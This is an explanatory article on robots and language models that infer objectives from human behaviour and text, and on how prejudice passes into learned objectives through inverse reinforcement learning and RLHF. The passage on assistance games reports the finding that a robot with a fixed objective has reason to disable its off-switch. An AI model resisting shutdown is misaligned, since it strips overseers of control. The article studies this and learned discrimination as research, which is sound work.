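# Robots That Learn Objectives from Observing People and Reading About Them: The Risk of Inheriting Human Prejudice

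## How can a robot learn its objective from watching people and reading?

A robot that chooses its own actions needs a rule for scoring outcomes, which artificial intelligence researchers call an objective or a reward function. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote the objective and the machine worked out how to achieve it. For example, a chess program's objective scores a win above a draw, and a delivery robot's scores a short route above a long one. Since the late 1990s, some researchers have worked on machines that infer the objective from what people do, and machines can now also draw on what people have written. Human behavior and writing contain prejudice, so a machine that learns from them may acquire it too.

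Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, made the case for learned objectives to a wide public in 2016, when Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which he leads. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the announcement to 29 August. In a statement reported in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn*, Russell said that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster". He wanted robots to learn by observing people and by reading, because almost everything people have written describes somebody doing something and somebody else's opinion of it.

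Russell's reason was that designers leave things out. In his example, a domestic robot is told to clean the bath and uses the mother's white dress as a rag. Everyone in the house knows that a clean dress matters more than a clean bath, so nobody thinks to write it down. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, Kumar's (2016) profile for the Future of Life Institute, describes a robot cook that is told to make a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. Russell thinks one failure of this kind has already happened. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which typically aim to maximize clicks, learn to make users' clicks more predictable, and that this may contribute to political polarization.

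Russell conceded at the launch that people differ widely in their values and are far from perfect at living up to them, and that both facts make it harder for a robot to learn what people want. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine of ideas, he more bluntly called humans "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed".

### Four ways to learn from people

A household robot might film a woman called Maria making herself a latte at seven every weekday morning. The learning method determines what the robot infers from the recordings.

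*Imitation learning* trains a machine to do what demonstrators did in the same situation. Each training example pairs a camera image with the movement Maria's hands made next, and training adjusts the model until it produces the right movement for each image. The robot ends up with a rule for which movement to make in each situation, which engineers call a policy. The policy contains no separate record of what the coffee is for. If the espresso machine breaks, the robot may keep pressing the dead button, because none of Maria's demonstrations showed it what else to do.

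*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the objective that would explain a person's movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function R and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible over time, usually the sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and searches for an R under which that behaviour would have earned at least as much as any alternative. From Maria's mornings, the robot might infer that a cup of coffee at seven has a high value and the effort of grinding beans has a small negative value. The objective is more useful than a record of movements because a robot that has it can look for the jar of instant coffee when the espresso machine is out of order.

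Russell explains in the Edge essay that the robot learns that coffee matters to its owner, without coming to desire coffee itself. A robot with an English owner would learn the same about tea. The weak point is the assumption that the person acts in accordance with some reward function. If Maria has been trying to give up caffeine and failing, she still behaves like someone who wants a latte. Her behaviour also doesn't settle what she values, which may be the caffeine, the warmth, or ten minutes alone before the children wake. Even an objective that scores every outcome at zero fits her behaviour perfectly, because it makes every action equally good.

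An *assistance game* accounts for that ambiguity. It models a person and a robot who share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. Russell and his colleagues first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It rests on three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019): the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible; the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The robot assigns a probability to each objective the person might have and revises these probabilities as it goes along.

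Suppose the robot knows that Maria prefers either coffee or tea and starts by giving each a probability of one half. It also knows that someone who prefers coffee makes it on 90% of mornings, and someone who prefers tea makes coffee on 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After one morning of coffee, the probability that Maria prefers coffee is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. After two, it is about 0.95.

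Suppose the robot now makes the drink. The right drink scores +1, the wrong drink −1, and bothering Maria with a question −0.1. After one morning's observation, making coffee without asking has an expected score of 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64. Asking first and then making the right drink scores 0.9, so the robot should ask. After two mornings, making coffee without asking scores slightly over 0.9, so the robot should no longer ask. A robot that had replaced its uncertainty with one fixed average objective would never ask, because no answer could change its plan. Russell makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that averaging the uncertainty away is harmless only when no further evidence about the person's preferences can arrive.

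The robot can also learn from being switched off. If Maria switches it off as it reaches for the coffee grinder, that is evidence that she did not want the grinder running, perhaps because the baby is asleep. As Kumar explains, Russell's group showed that a robot with a fixed objective has reason to disable its off-switch, while one that is unsure of the objective has reason to leave the switch alone. The robot also treats spoken requests as evidence, not as final orders. Maria can teach it on purpose too, for example by leaving her favourite cup beside the machine. Plain inverse reinforcement learning does not account for such teaching, because it assumes she acts as if the robot were not there.

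*Training on text*, by contrast, teaches a system patterns of words. A language model is a system that learns to predict text. Given the words "every morning she made herself a cup of", it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training on an enormous body of writing pushes those probabilities towards the words writers used. "Coffee" will get a high probability because many people have written it in that sentence or one like it. The prediction isn't based on Maria, so if she drinks tea, the model will still favour coffee until someone tells it otherwise.

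This differs considerably from the reading that Russell proposed in 2016. In his proposal, a robot would treat books, films and records as evidence about what people care about, and weigh that evidence as it weighs its observations of Maria's mornings. Stories would be an obvious source because they are full of approval and blame. A language model's basic training has no such step. It trains the model to reproduce the text, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason.

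### Robots trained on human video

Most working robots still don't learn from watching people or reading. They follow fixed programs, or a person steers them from a distance, as Parada (2026) points out in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a Google DeepMind announcement from July. Robots that do learn mostly learn by imitation. "It's all learning from demonstration", the designer of a set of household challenges for humanoid robots said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings until the robot can do the task itself. The designer had expected jobs such as spreading peanut butter to need a sense of touch, but more video demonstrations were enough.

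Teaching a robot by steering it hundreds of times is slow and costly, but there are already many videos of people using their hands. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for converting these videos into robot movements. The method reconstructs the hand and the object it holds in three dimensions and follows both from frame to frame. It then searches in a physics simulator for motions of a robot hand that move the object in the same way. The search succeeded on 71% of 655 reconstructed clips, compared with 25% for the earlier method it built on. The team produced 500 motions that people had checked, 53% of them from internet video, and ran ten on a real robot, including whisking, pouring and hammering.

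*Do as I Do* produces data and plays it back, but it does not report a robot that learned a general skill from the data. Only 83 of 2,000 ten-second clips from a public collection were good enough to use, even though the collection's makers had already filtered it for people handling objects.

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of a robot learning only from human video. A person wearing camera glasses performed each task for 30 minutes, and a model was trained on the footage. The robot then succeeded 92.5% of the time on average across four real tasks. With 15 minutes of footage, the success rate was 75%. Training on the same amount of time spent steering a robot gave a success rate 41 percentage points lower.

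Other groups rely on large amounts of video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes how collections of first-person video for robot training have grown. One project, EgoScale, used over 20,000 hours, and another, Dyna-2, used a million, or about 114 years. In both, action prediction improved with more video. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that varied sources and detailed written captions also help, and that the gain is larger for wrist movements than for finger movements. Human video is seldom enough on its own, however. According to *DexCast* (2026), methods that learn from large video collections still need robot demonstrations at a later stage. *CogACT2* (2026) takes only about one in nineteen training samples from human hands, and finishes training with demonstrations of the particular task.

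*Do as I Do* probably leaves very little room for prejudice. The method keeps only the hand and the object from a scene, so the data don't include the person about to receive the cup. A prejudiced person can still teach a robot to pour well. The risk grows when the training data include the other people in the room, or when a system has to decide whom to pour for.

### Language models as robot controllers

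A language model increasingly makes that decision. Google DeepMind's robots divide the work between two models. A reasoning model, which Parada calls the robot's "high-level brain", takes the instruction, looks at the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model then carries out the steps by turning camera images and words into motor commands. This second model can start from extensive general training, so a version that runs on the robot itself typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body.

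*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the latest version on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with 96% success. The reasoning model ran the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The trial is still a proof of concept, and handling brackets is easier than interacting with people.

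General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also control a robot without a dedicated robot model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model made five practice attempts and then ten scored attempts in new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra had perfect scores at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. The models did badly at housework. Across all of them, five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

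Language models are improving at robot control so quickly that findings can go out of date within months. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly but did much better when supervising an already trained controller. By 23 November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second on its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The index is the company's own, and Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

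One of Artificial Analysis' ten tasks resembles the situation in Maria's kitchen. The robot must pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, and it succeeds if at least 150 millilitres go through and no more than 5% spills. The test's designers wrote that objective by hand, the traditional way, and the model only had to achieve it. In a home, the instruction might be "make coffee for everyone", which doesn't specify who counts as everyone, who comes first or whether to ask about milk. A robot that uses a language model as its planner has to fill these gaps, largely with what the model absorbed from text.

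### How practice differs from Russell's proposal

Robots now watch people and, through language models, read, so in that sense the 2016 proposal has come true. But most of these systems imitate actions or predict words, and the published methods do not include what Russell considers essential, an explicit and revisable uncertainty about what people want. Wang and colleagues' robot has a policy, and *EgoStudy* scores its models by their error in predicting actions. Such a model can be uncertain about what a demonstrator would do next, but it does not estimate whether Maria would have been glad of it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls uncertainty about objectives "relatively unstudied" in the field.

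Other methods can partly substitute for an assistance game. According to Parada's July announcement, Google DeepMind tests whether its reasoning model recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. A language model can also ask Maria whether she wants milk, and often will. Such behaviour is useful and resembles what an assistance game would produce, but it comes from training on examples of sensible conduct, which does not guarantee that the robot will ask about things it has wrongly taken for granted.

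The basic assistance game has one robot and one person, so it doesn't cover what a machine should do when its actions affect several people. Russell lists this as an open problem, which includes what to do about the preferences of evil individuals.

### Prejudice, stereotype and discrimination

A robot encounters prejudice, stereotypes and discrimination in different ways, although people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Prejudice* is a more favourable or less favourable attitude to people because of the group they belong to rather than anything they did. It includes undeserved warmth towards one's own group as well as hostility towards another. A *stereotype* is a belief about what the members of a group are like. *Discrimination* is treating a person worse because of their group membership.

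Suppose two couriers come to Maria's door on the same cold morning. She invites one in for coffee but leaves the other on the step, because she can tell from his accent that he comes from a region whose people she dislikes and believes are thieves. Her dislike is prejudice, her belief that they are thieves is a stereotype, and leaving him on the step is discrimination.

Maria's feelings, beliefs and behavior go together, but they don't have to. She might dislike the courier and still give him coffee out of good manners. She might believe that people from his region are excellent cooks, which is a stereotype without ill will. Her teenage son, who has no feelings about the region, might still leave the courier out in the cold because that is the rule in his mother's house.

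The robot's camera records who came in and who got coffee. It cannot record Maria's dislike or her belief about thieves, but people often write down beliefs like hers, and language models are trained on such writing.

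## How does prejudice pass from behaviour into a learned objective?

Suppose a robot watches the receptionist at a housing advice office so that it can later run the desk. Each morning two visitors arrive together, one from group A and one from group B. According to the robot's records, they need help equally, but the receptionist helps the visitor from group A first on 70% of mornings, and nobody tells the robot why.

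An imitation learner that picks its actions at random in the proportions it has learned also helps A first on 70% of mornings. Engineers often have a trained model take its most likely action instead, and then it would help A first every time. Deleting the visitors' group from the data is not a reliable safeguard. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* that a robot trained on human demonstrations can pick up a trait such as gender from other details of the recordings, even if nobody enters it as an input. At the advice office, an accent or a postcode on a form could indicate a visitor's group.

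An inverse reinforcement learner needs a rule connecting what a person wants to what the person does, and the standard one is the noisy-choice model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

P(A) is the probability that the receptionist helps A first. R_A and R_B are the values he places on helping A first and helping B first, and β measures how reliably he picks the option he values more. At β = 0 he picks each option half the time, and at a very high β he almost always picks the one he values more. Solving for the difference in value gives R_A − R_B = ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) / β. If β = 1 and P(A) = 0.7, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The robot now has an objective in which helping A first is worth 0.85 more than helping B first.

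The gap of 0.85 depends on β. With β = 2 the same mornings would give a gap of 0.42, and with β = 0.5 a gap of 1.69, because the behaviour determines only the product of β and the gap. The robot therefore can't distinguish a mild preference in a consistent person from a strong preference in an erratic one. With any of these values, though, it concludes that A should come first.

### How a tendency becomes a rule

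A robot that maximises this objective helps A first every morning. The receptionist let B go first on three mornings in ten, but the robot never does, because the gap of 0.85 is more than zero. A gap of 0.01 would have the same effect.

Engineers want this sharpening in most applications. If Maria puts salt in her coffee one morning in fifty, her robot shouldn't do the same. Under the noisy-choice model, the rarer choice counts as a slip, and maximising removes it, so a machine can become better at a task than the person it learned from. At the advice office, however, the robot discards as slips the mornings when B went first.

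The receptionist's apparent slips may have been deliberate. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that independently arrived at the same formula. They note that a person who maximises a fixed reward would, in general, always choose the same action in the same situation. Economists explain the apparent randomness by assuming that the person sees things the observer doesn't. On the mornings when B went first, perhaps she had a crying child with her and the robot's records left the child out. The formula is the same whether the receptionist makes mistakes or responds to hidden facts, but if the receptionist is responding to hidden facts, a robot that learns to always put A first fails to learn the receptionist's good judgement.

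The method can work very well when there are many choices to learn from and the stakes for other people are low. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which a Google team used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off distance, traffic, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Even in this case, drivers may judge a street's safety partly by who lives there.

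Chatbot training offers a precise account of the sharpening, because it has the same two steps. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward to their choices using the noisy-choice formula, and further training pushes the language model towards high reward. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove what the best possible model looks like under this procedure. If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and λ is the strength of the penalty, then

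odds of A = starting odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

If the starting odds are even and λ = 1, the model gives each answer as often as people preferred it. In practice λ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds of people preferring an answer to the tenth power or higher. At λ = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. The receptionist's 70% would become 99.98%, so B would go first about once in 4,800 mornings.

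Slocum and colleagues also offer a modified penalty that can restore the original proportions. They found that stopping short of full restoration works best, partly because some disagreement in the data is random error that is better removed. In the advice office, restoring the proportions would only bring the robot back to 70%, making it as prejudiced as the receptionist.

The starting odds matter too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a very lopsided starting model outweighs people's preferences. Suppose the starting model favours A by 99 to 1 and is trained by a new receptionist who prefers B 70% of the time. At λ = 1, the trained model still favours A about 98% of the time. A smaller λ gives the feedback more weight, but a model that starts with zero probability of choosing B will never choose it at any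 λ, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A robot whose planner is a language model starts with whatever leanings the model learned from text, so a fair demonstrator may not be enough to correct them.

### Four explanations for the same 70%

The receptionist may dislike people from group B. He may want to help whoever needs it most but wrongly believe that people from group B need less help. He may turn to the visitor from group A out of habit and be dismayed to discover it. Or the records may be incomplete, and the visitor from group A did need help more on 70% of mornings.

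If dislike is the explanation, a robot that serves the receptionist's preferences would put A first whenever the two need help equally. It would also put A first when B needs help slightly more, unless the difference in need outweighs the dislike. Whether a robot ought to serve such a preference is a separate, moral question.

If the receptionist has a false belief, the robot should help the neediest, as he is trying to do. A robot that knows the visitors' actual needs would let them take turns when their needs are equal and put visitor B first when B needs help more. It could also tell the receptionist that he is mistaken.

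If the receptionist is acting out of habit, the same conduct at the desk is appropriate, but queue numbers would help him more than correcting his beliefs, because he has no false belief to correct.

If the need really differed, the robot should look for whatever the receptionist noticed. If it can detect that, it will help A first on about 70% of mornings and B first on the rest. A robot that can't, and goes by group instead, will help A first every morning and be wrong on about 30% of them.

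Of these explanations, only dislike gives the robot a reason to put A first when both visitors need help equally. Yet plain inverse reinforcement learning builds that ranking into the objective whatever the true cause. A robot that instead assumes the receptionist is fair and well informed wrongly concludes that people from group B need less help, and it may apply that conclusion to other decisions, such as whom to phone back. Human observers are also prone to this misattribution.

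### Why more observation does not settle it

Watching for longer makes the robot's estimate of the receptionist's preference for A more precise, but it doesn't reveal the reason for that preference. After ten mornings, seven of them with A first, the estimated gap of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.69, so the true gap could easily be zero. After a thousand mornings with A first at the same rate, the standard error is about 0.07, which is small enough to establish that the receptionist favours A.

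Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so watching more would teach it nothing.

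Any reward function is then compatible with the behaviour. We can attribute any wants to the receptionist and still explain what he does by adding a planner that makes him do it regardless of what he wants. The proof takes two lines. This ambiguity is worse than the familiar kinds in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, such as adding a constant to every reward, which changes no choice. An observer can resolve some others by watching a perfectly rational person in many different settings. But if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, it may not be able to resolve this ambiguity however many settings it watches.

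The obvious reply is that the observer should prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since every explanation has to generate the behaviour, none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

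- The receptionist wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- At every moment he wants to do precisely what he is doing, and he is perfectly rational.
- At every moment he wants to avoid what he is doing, and he is perfectly anti-rational.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two of extra code. A sensible account of the receptionist needs much more, such as how strong each of his biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it. They note, among other things, that Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an explanation must contain information beyond the behaviour itself.

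Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. One explanation might be that the receptionist wants to help the neediest first and does so imperfectly. Another reverses the sign of every reward and reverses the planner to match, so that he wants to help the neediest last and is bad at it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and their programs are almost equally long.

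Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a technical weakness in the argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. They therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. In practice, nobody builds robots with so few assumptions, but this means that the assumptions decide the outcome. Whether the robot attributes dislike or a false belief to the receptionist depends on what its designers assumed about him, and watching him for longer cannot correct a wrong assumption.

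Armstrong and Mindermann draw a similar conclusion. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, and they propose giving machines "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently make such assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's motives and often agree.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a framework for making these assumptions explicit. It describes assuming nothing as hopeless and assuming perfect rationality as too restrictive. Instead, the designer fixes some features of the person and learns the rest, which can include biased beliefs, from behaviour. The designer could assume the receptionist's beliefs are accurate and infer that he dislikes B, or assume his preferences are fair and infer that he holds a stereotype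 about B. Both models fit the 70% equally well, so the designer still has to choose between them.

With assumptions about how errors change over time, a robot can sometimes infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning how to act well. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how the person improves, some methods for inferring preferences have guarantees, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. If a new receptionist's 70% drifted towards 50% as he got to know the visitors, the robot would have some reason to treat the early pattern as a mistake. But that drift depends on him finding out that he was wrong, and he may never do so if visitors from group B wait quietly and go home.

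### Taste, statistics and false beliefs

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1950s, mostly in employers rather than receptionists. In 1957 Gary Becker described discrimination that comes from taste, in which an employer dislikes dealing with members of a group. In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described statistical discrimination, in which an employer can't observe how productive an applicant is and so relies on the average for the applicant's group, without disliking anyone. Phelps assumed that the groups differed for reasons unrelated to the employer's expectation. In Arrow's version the expectation can cause the difference, for example because people who expect rejection don't bother to train. In both versions the employer's belief about the average is correct.

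Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, study what happens when the belief is false. A simplified version of their model fits the receptionist. Let t be the extra value he places on helping A, let n be how much greater he believes A's need to be, and keep β at 1. The probability that he helps A first is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(t + n))), which is 70% whenever t + n = 0.85. He could dislike group B and have accurate beliefs (t = 0.85, n = 0), or have no dislike but falsely believe that A's need is greater (t = 0, n = 0.85). He could even be slightly fond of group B (t = −0.15) and still keep its members waiting because n = 1. Bohren and colleagues call the set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. They prove that a person's choices alone can identify the curve but not the person's position on it.

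Knowing the facts about the two groups does not solve the problem either. Researchers commonly compare people's decisions with real outcomes. If employers favour one of two equally productive groups, the researchers attribute the difference to taste. That inference is valid only if the employers knew the groups were equally productive. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of discrimination published in leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether taste or statistics was responsible, but fewer than 7% tested whether people's beliefs about the groups were accurate. A robot that can see both visitors' needs and assumes that the receptionist sees them too would make the same error.

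Their experiment shows how large the error can be. They had 589 online workers in the United States and India answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, saw workers' profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. Employers earned one cent for every question a hired worker had answered correctly, so the most they would pay, in cents, can be compared directly with the worker's number of correct answers.

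| Average difference | Indian workers compared with Americans | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered (cents) | +2.14 | +1.05 |
| Questions answered correctly | −0.65 | +3.32 |
| Employers' estimate of correct answers | +2.72 | +1.89 |

Employers paid Indian workers more than Americans, although the Indians did no better. The employers had believed that Indians would do considerably better, and this belief more than accounts for the difference in pay. What remains suggests a slight preference against Indians. The usual assumption that employers' beliefs are accurate would instead lead us to infer a preference for Indians. Under the same assumption, men's pay would suggest a preference against men worth 2.27 cents, which falls to 0.84 cents when the employers' actual beliefs are taken into account.

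Bohren and colleagues then told the employers the true averages and let them make more offers. The advantage for Indian workers fell by half. But the difference in pay between men and women increased, because employers had underestimated how far ahead the men were. Correcting a false belief therefore doesn't always make people treat two groups more equally. The employers were also judging written profiles in what they knew was a study, so dislike probably affected their offers less than it would have if they had met the workers in person.

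The experiment suggests that a robot, besides watching, could ask the receptionist how much help he thinks each visitor needs. It could also put a card on the desk stating each visitor's need and see whether the 70% changes. The split should move to about 50% if a false belief caused it, and stay at 70% if dislike did. But some false beliefs come from dislike. Bohren and colleagues expect people who hold such beliefs to ignore the correction, so in this test they would look like people who simply dislike the group.

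### Habits that people would disown

A receptionist who turns to A out of habit may give accurate answers about need and sincerely deny any dislike. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) discusses cases like this, and its subtitle argues that algorithms "should infer mental state and not just predict behavior". The paper compares the task to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long sound takes to return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Someone with data about behaviour likewise needs psychology to work out what people want, although behaviour, unlike a sonar reading, looks as if anyone could read it directly.

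Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that orders more of whatever its owner eats. It has the same problem as a robot watching Maria fail to give up caffeine. The owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags, but the pantry detects how quickly they run out and orders large ones. More data would improve its predictions without bringing it any closer to what the owner wants.

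This criticism also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, even though it tries to infer what people want. The noisy-choice model assumes only that people choose what they value, with random errors. Errors caused by a habit always go in the same direction, so the model treats the habit as part of what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of this kind make the inference inaccurate.

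Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether algorithms become more prejudiced when they learn from quick, habitual behaviour. They added a term to the formula for how people choose. The term reduces the apparent value of anything that comes from another group, and they assumed that the reduction is greater when people choose quickly. An algorithm without this term will wrongly treat the reduction as a real preference.

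In Agan and colleagues' first experiment, 981 people chose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender, so the names were unrelated to the films. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For people with a fast countdown clock on the screen, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the hurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by the person's own group about one position higher than other films, and the second ranked them 2.7 positions higher.

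A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. The men preferred their own group by less than one percentage point whether or not they were hurried, and the researchers could not distinguish either preference from chance. The algorithms still ranked own-group films higher, by 1.9 positions when trained on unhurried choices and 3.3 when trained on hurried ones. Part of the reason is that an algorithm predicts from a few recorded features and averages over everything else that influences a choice, so the group accounts for a larger share of the differences between predictions than of the differences between real choices. Ranking the films can also turn even a tiny difference in predicted interest into a difference in position.

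Agan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Facebook. They had American users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each post in their News Feed, where people mostly scroll and click without much thought. Posts by friends of another race appeared lower in the feed than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the user wanted to see both equally. The researchers detected no bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which users say they consider more carefully. They found the same contrast between Hindus and Muslims in India. The two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways too, and outsiders can't inspect them, so the laboratory results are better evidence that haste is the cause. Users might also have rated posts politely rather than honestly, though none of the 50 users who were asked what the study was about mentioned race.

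A robot at the advice office could use the same clue. If the receptionist favours A on busy mornings but treats the visitors equally on quiet ones, habit is a good explanation. The robot can notice this only if it records how busy the desk was, a detail designers can easily overlook. Kleinberg and colleagues report that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. As far as they know, the data used to train diagnostic systems typically omit how long the radiologist had been working.

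Their approach has a limit that matters particularly for prejudice. They define a person's preferences as what the person would choose after more deliberate thought, and they concede that nobody can measure true preferences. Even the least hurried behaviour on record may contain some bias. To estimate what people would choose with more thought, a designer would need a mathematical model of haste and prejudice, which psychologists have not yet produced. Some people also remain prejudiced after careful thought, and slowing down will only reveal their prejudice more clearly.

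### What uncertainty repairs

A robot playing an assistance game can keep considering all four explanations. Suppose it starts by giving dislike, false belief, habit and a real difference in need a probability of one quarter each. All four predict that A will go first on 70% of mornings, so what the robot sees each morning is equally likely under all of them and leaves their probabilities unchanged. Even after a thousand mornings, the robot doesn't know why A goes first. Unlike the plain inverse reinforcement learner, it includes this uncertainty in its objective, which gives it a reason to ask, and perhaps to let visitors take turns in the meantime.

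The robot also has a reason to run tests. Suppose it puts out the card showing each visitor's need, and over the next forty mornings on which the needs are equal, A and B each go first twenty times. If dislike were the cause, A would still be expected to go first 70% of the time, whereas a false belief would lead to an even split. By Bayes' rule, a false belief is now about 33 times as probable as dislike, so the robot has learned more from these forty mornings than from a thousand without the card.

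All this depends on the robot having the right explanations on its list, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If the designers assumed that the receptionist has accurate beliefs, no bad habits and only random errors, and that the records are complete, then the robot can be uncertain only about the size of the gap between R_A and R_B. After a thousand mornings it is practically certain that the gap is positive, so it stops asking. If the receptionist comes over and helps a visitor from group B first, the robot counts that as one of the 30% of mornings on which he slips. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what a person wants can produce disastrous decisions with high confidence, and this also applies to assistance games.

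A robot doesn't need a complete theory of prejudice to avoid inheriting it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a system that can't tell why someone did something should at least keep a "psychological uncertainty interval", a range of mental states that would fit the behaviour. Their improved pantry readily orders the vegetables but allows for several possible motives behind the Doritos. Designers could similarly let a robot learn quickly how someone likes their coffee, but make it slower to conclude anything from whom that person serves first.

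Uncertainty does not help, however, when the robot has correctly identified a dislike. If the receptionist thinks it over and says he would rather help people from group A first, the robot has no reason to keep asking him. In a basic assistance game only his preferences count, so the robot will help group A first.

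## What have experiments found when learners watch prejudiced people?

In theory, a robot that watches the receptionist ends up putting visitors from group A first. Psychologists have tested a similar prediction on people by letting one person watch another choose between members of two groups. In *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (2024), Schultner, Lindström and colleagues ran six such experiments with 1,550 participants in total. The observers picked up the preferences they had watched and came to believe, falsely, that the favoured group had behaved better.

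As demonstrators with a known prejudice, the researchers used recordings of earlier participants who had read that one group was honest and came from a safe, prosperous place, while the other was hostile and dishonest and came from a poor, violent one. The descriptions drew on stereotypes of White and Black Americans, but the groups had neutral labels and the players appeared only as avatars. In each of up to 160 rounds, the demonstrator saw one player from each group and had two seconds to pick one. The chosen player then either shared a point or kept it. Each group had four players, who shared 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the time, so both groups shared half the time on average and nothing that happened in the game supported the descriptions.

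Each observer watched one demonstrator's session but had not read the descriptions. Observers then chose between the same players up to 96 times and earned a cash bonus for picking players who shared. They got no feedback at this stage, so they could rely only on what they had learned by watching.

In the first experiment, 290 students correctly learned to prefer generous players, but they also tended to prefer the group with the flattering description, which they had never read. The more strongly a demonstrator favoured a group, the more strongly that demonstrator's observers did. The correlation was 0.29, so differences between demonstrators account for only about 8% of the differences between observers. The average effect was also small, because many demonstrators had ignored the descriptions or even favoured the other group. Demonstrators overall chose the flattered group 53.8% of the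 time, and their observers chose it 53% of the time. A repeat with 114 online workers had similar results.

Schultner and colleagues then showed 140 new people only the more biased half of the demonstrators, who had picked the flattered group 63.4% of the time. These observers picked it 61% of the time.

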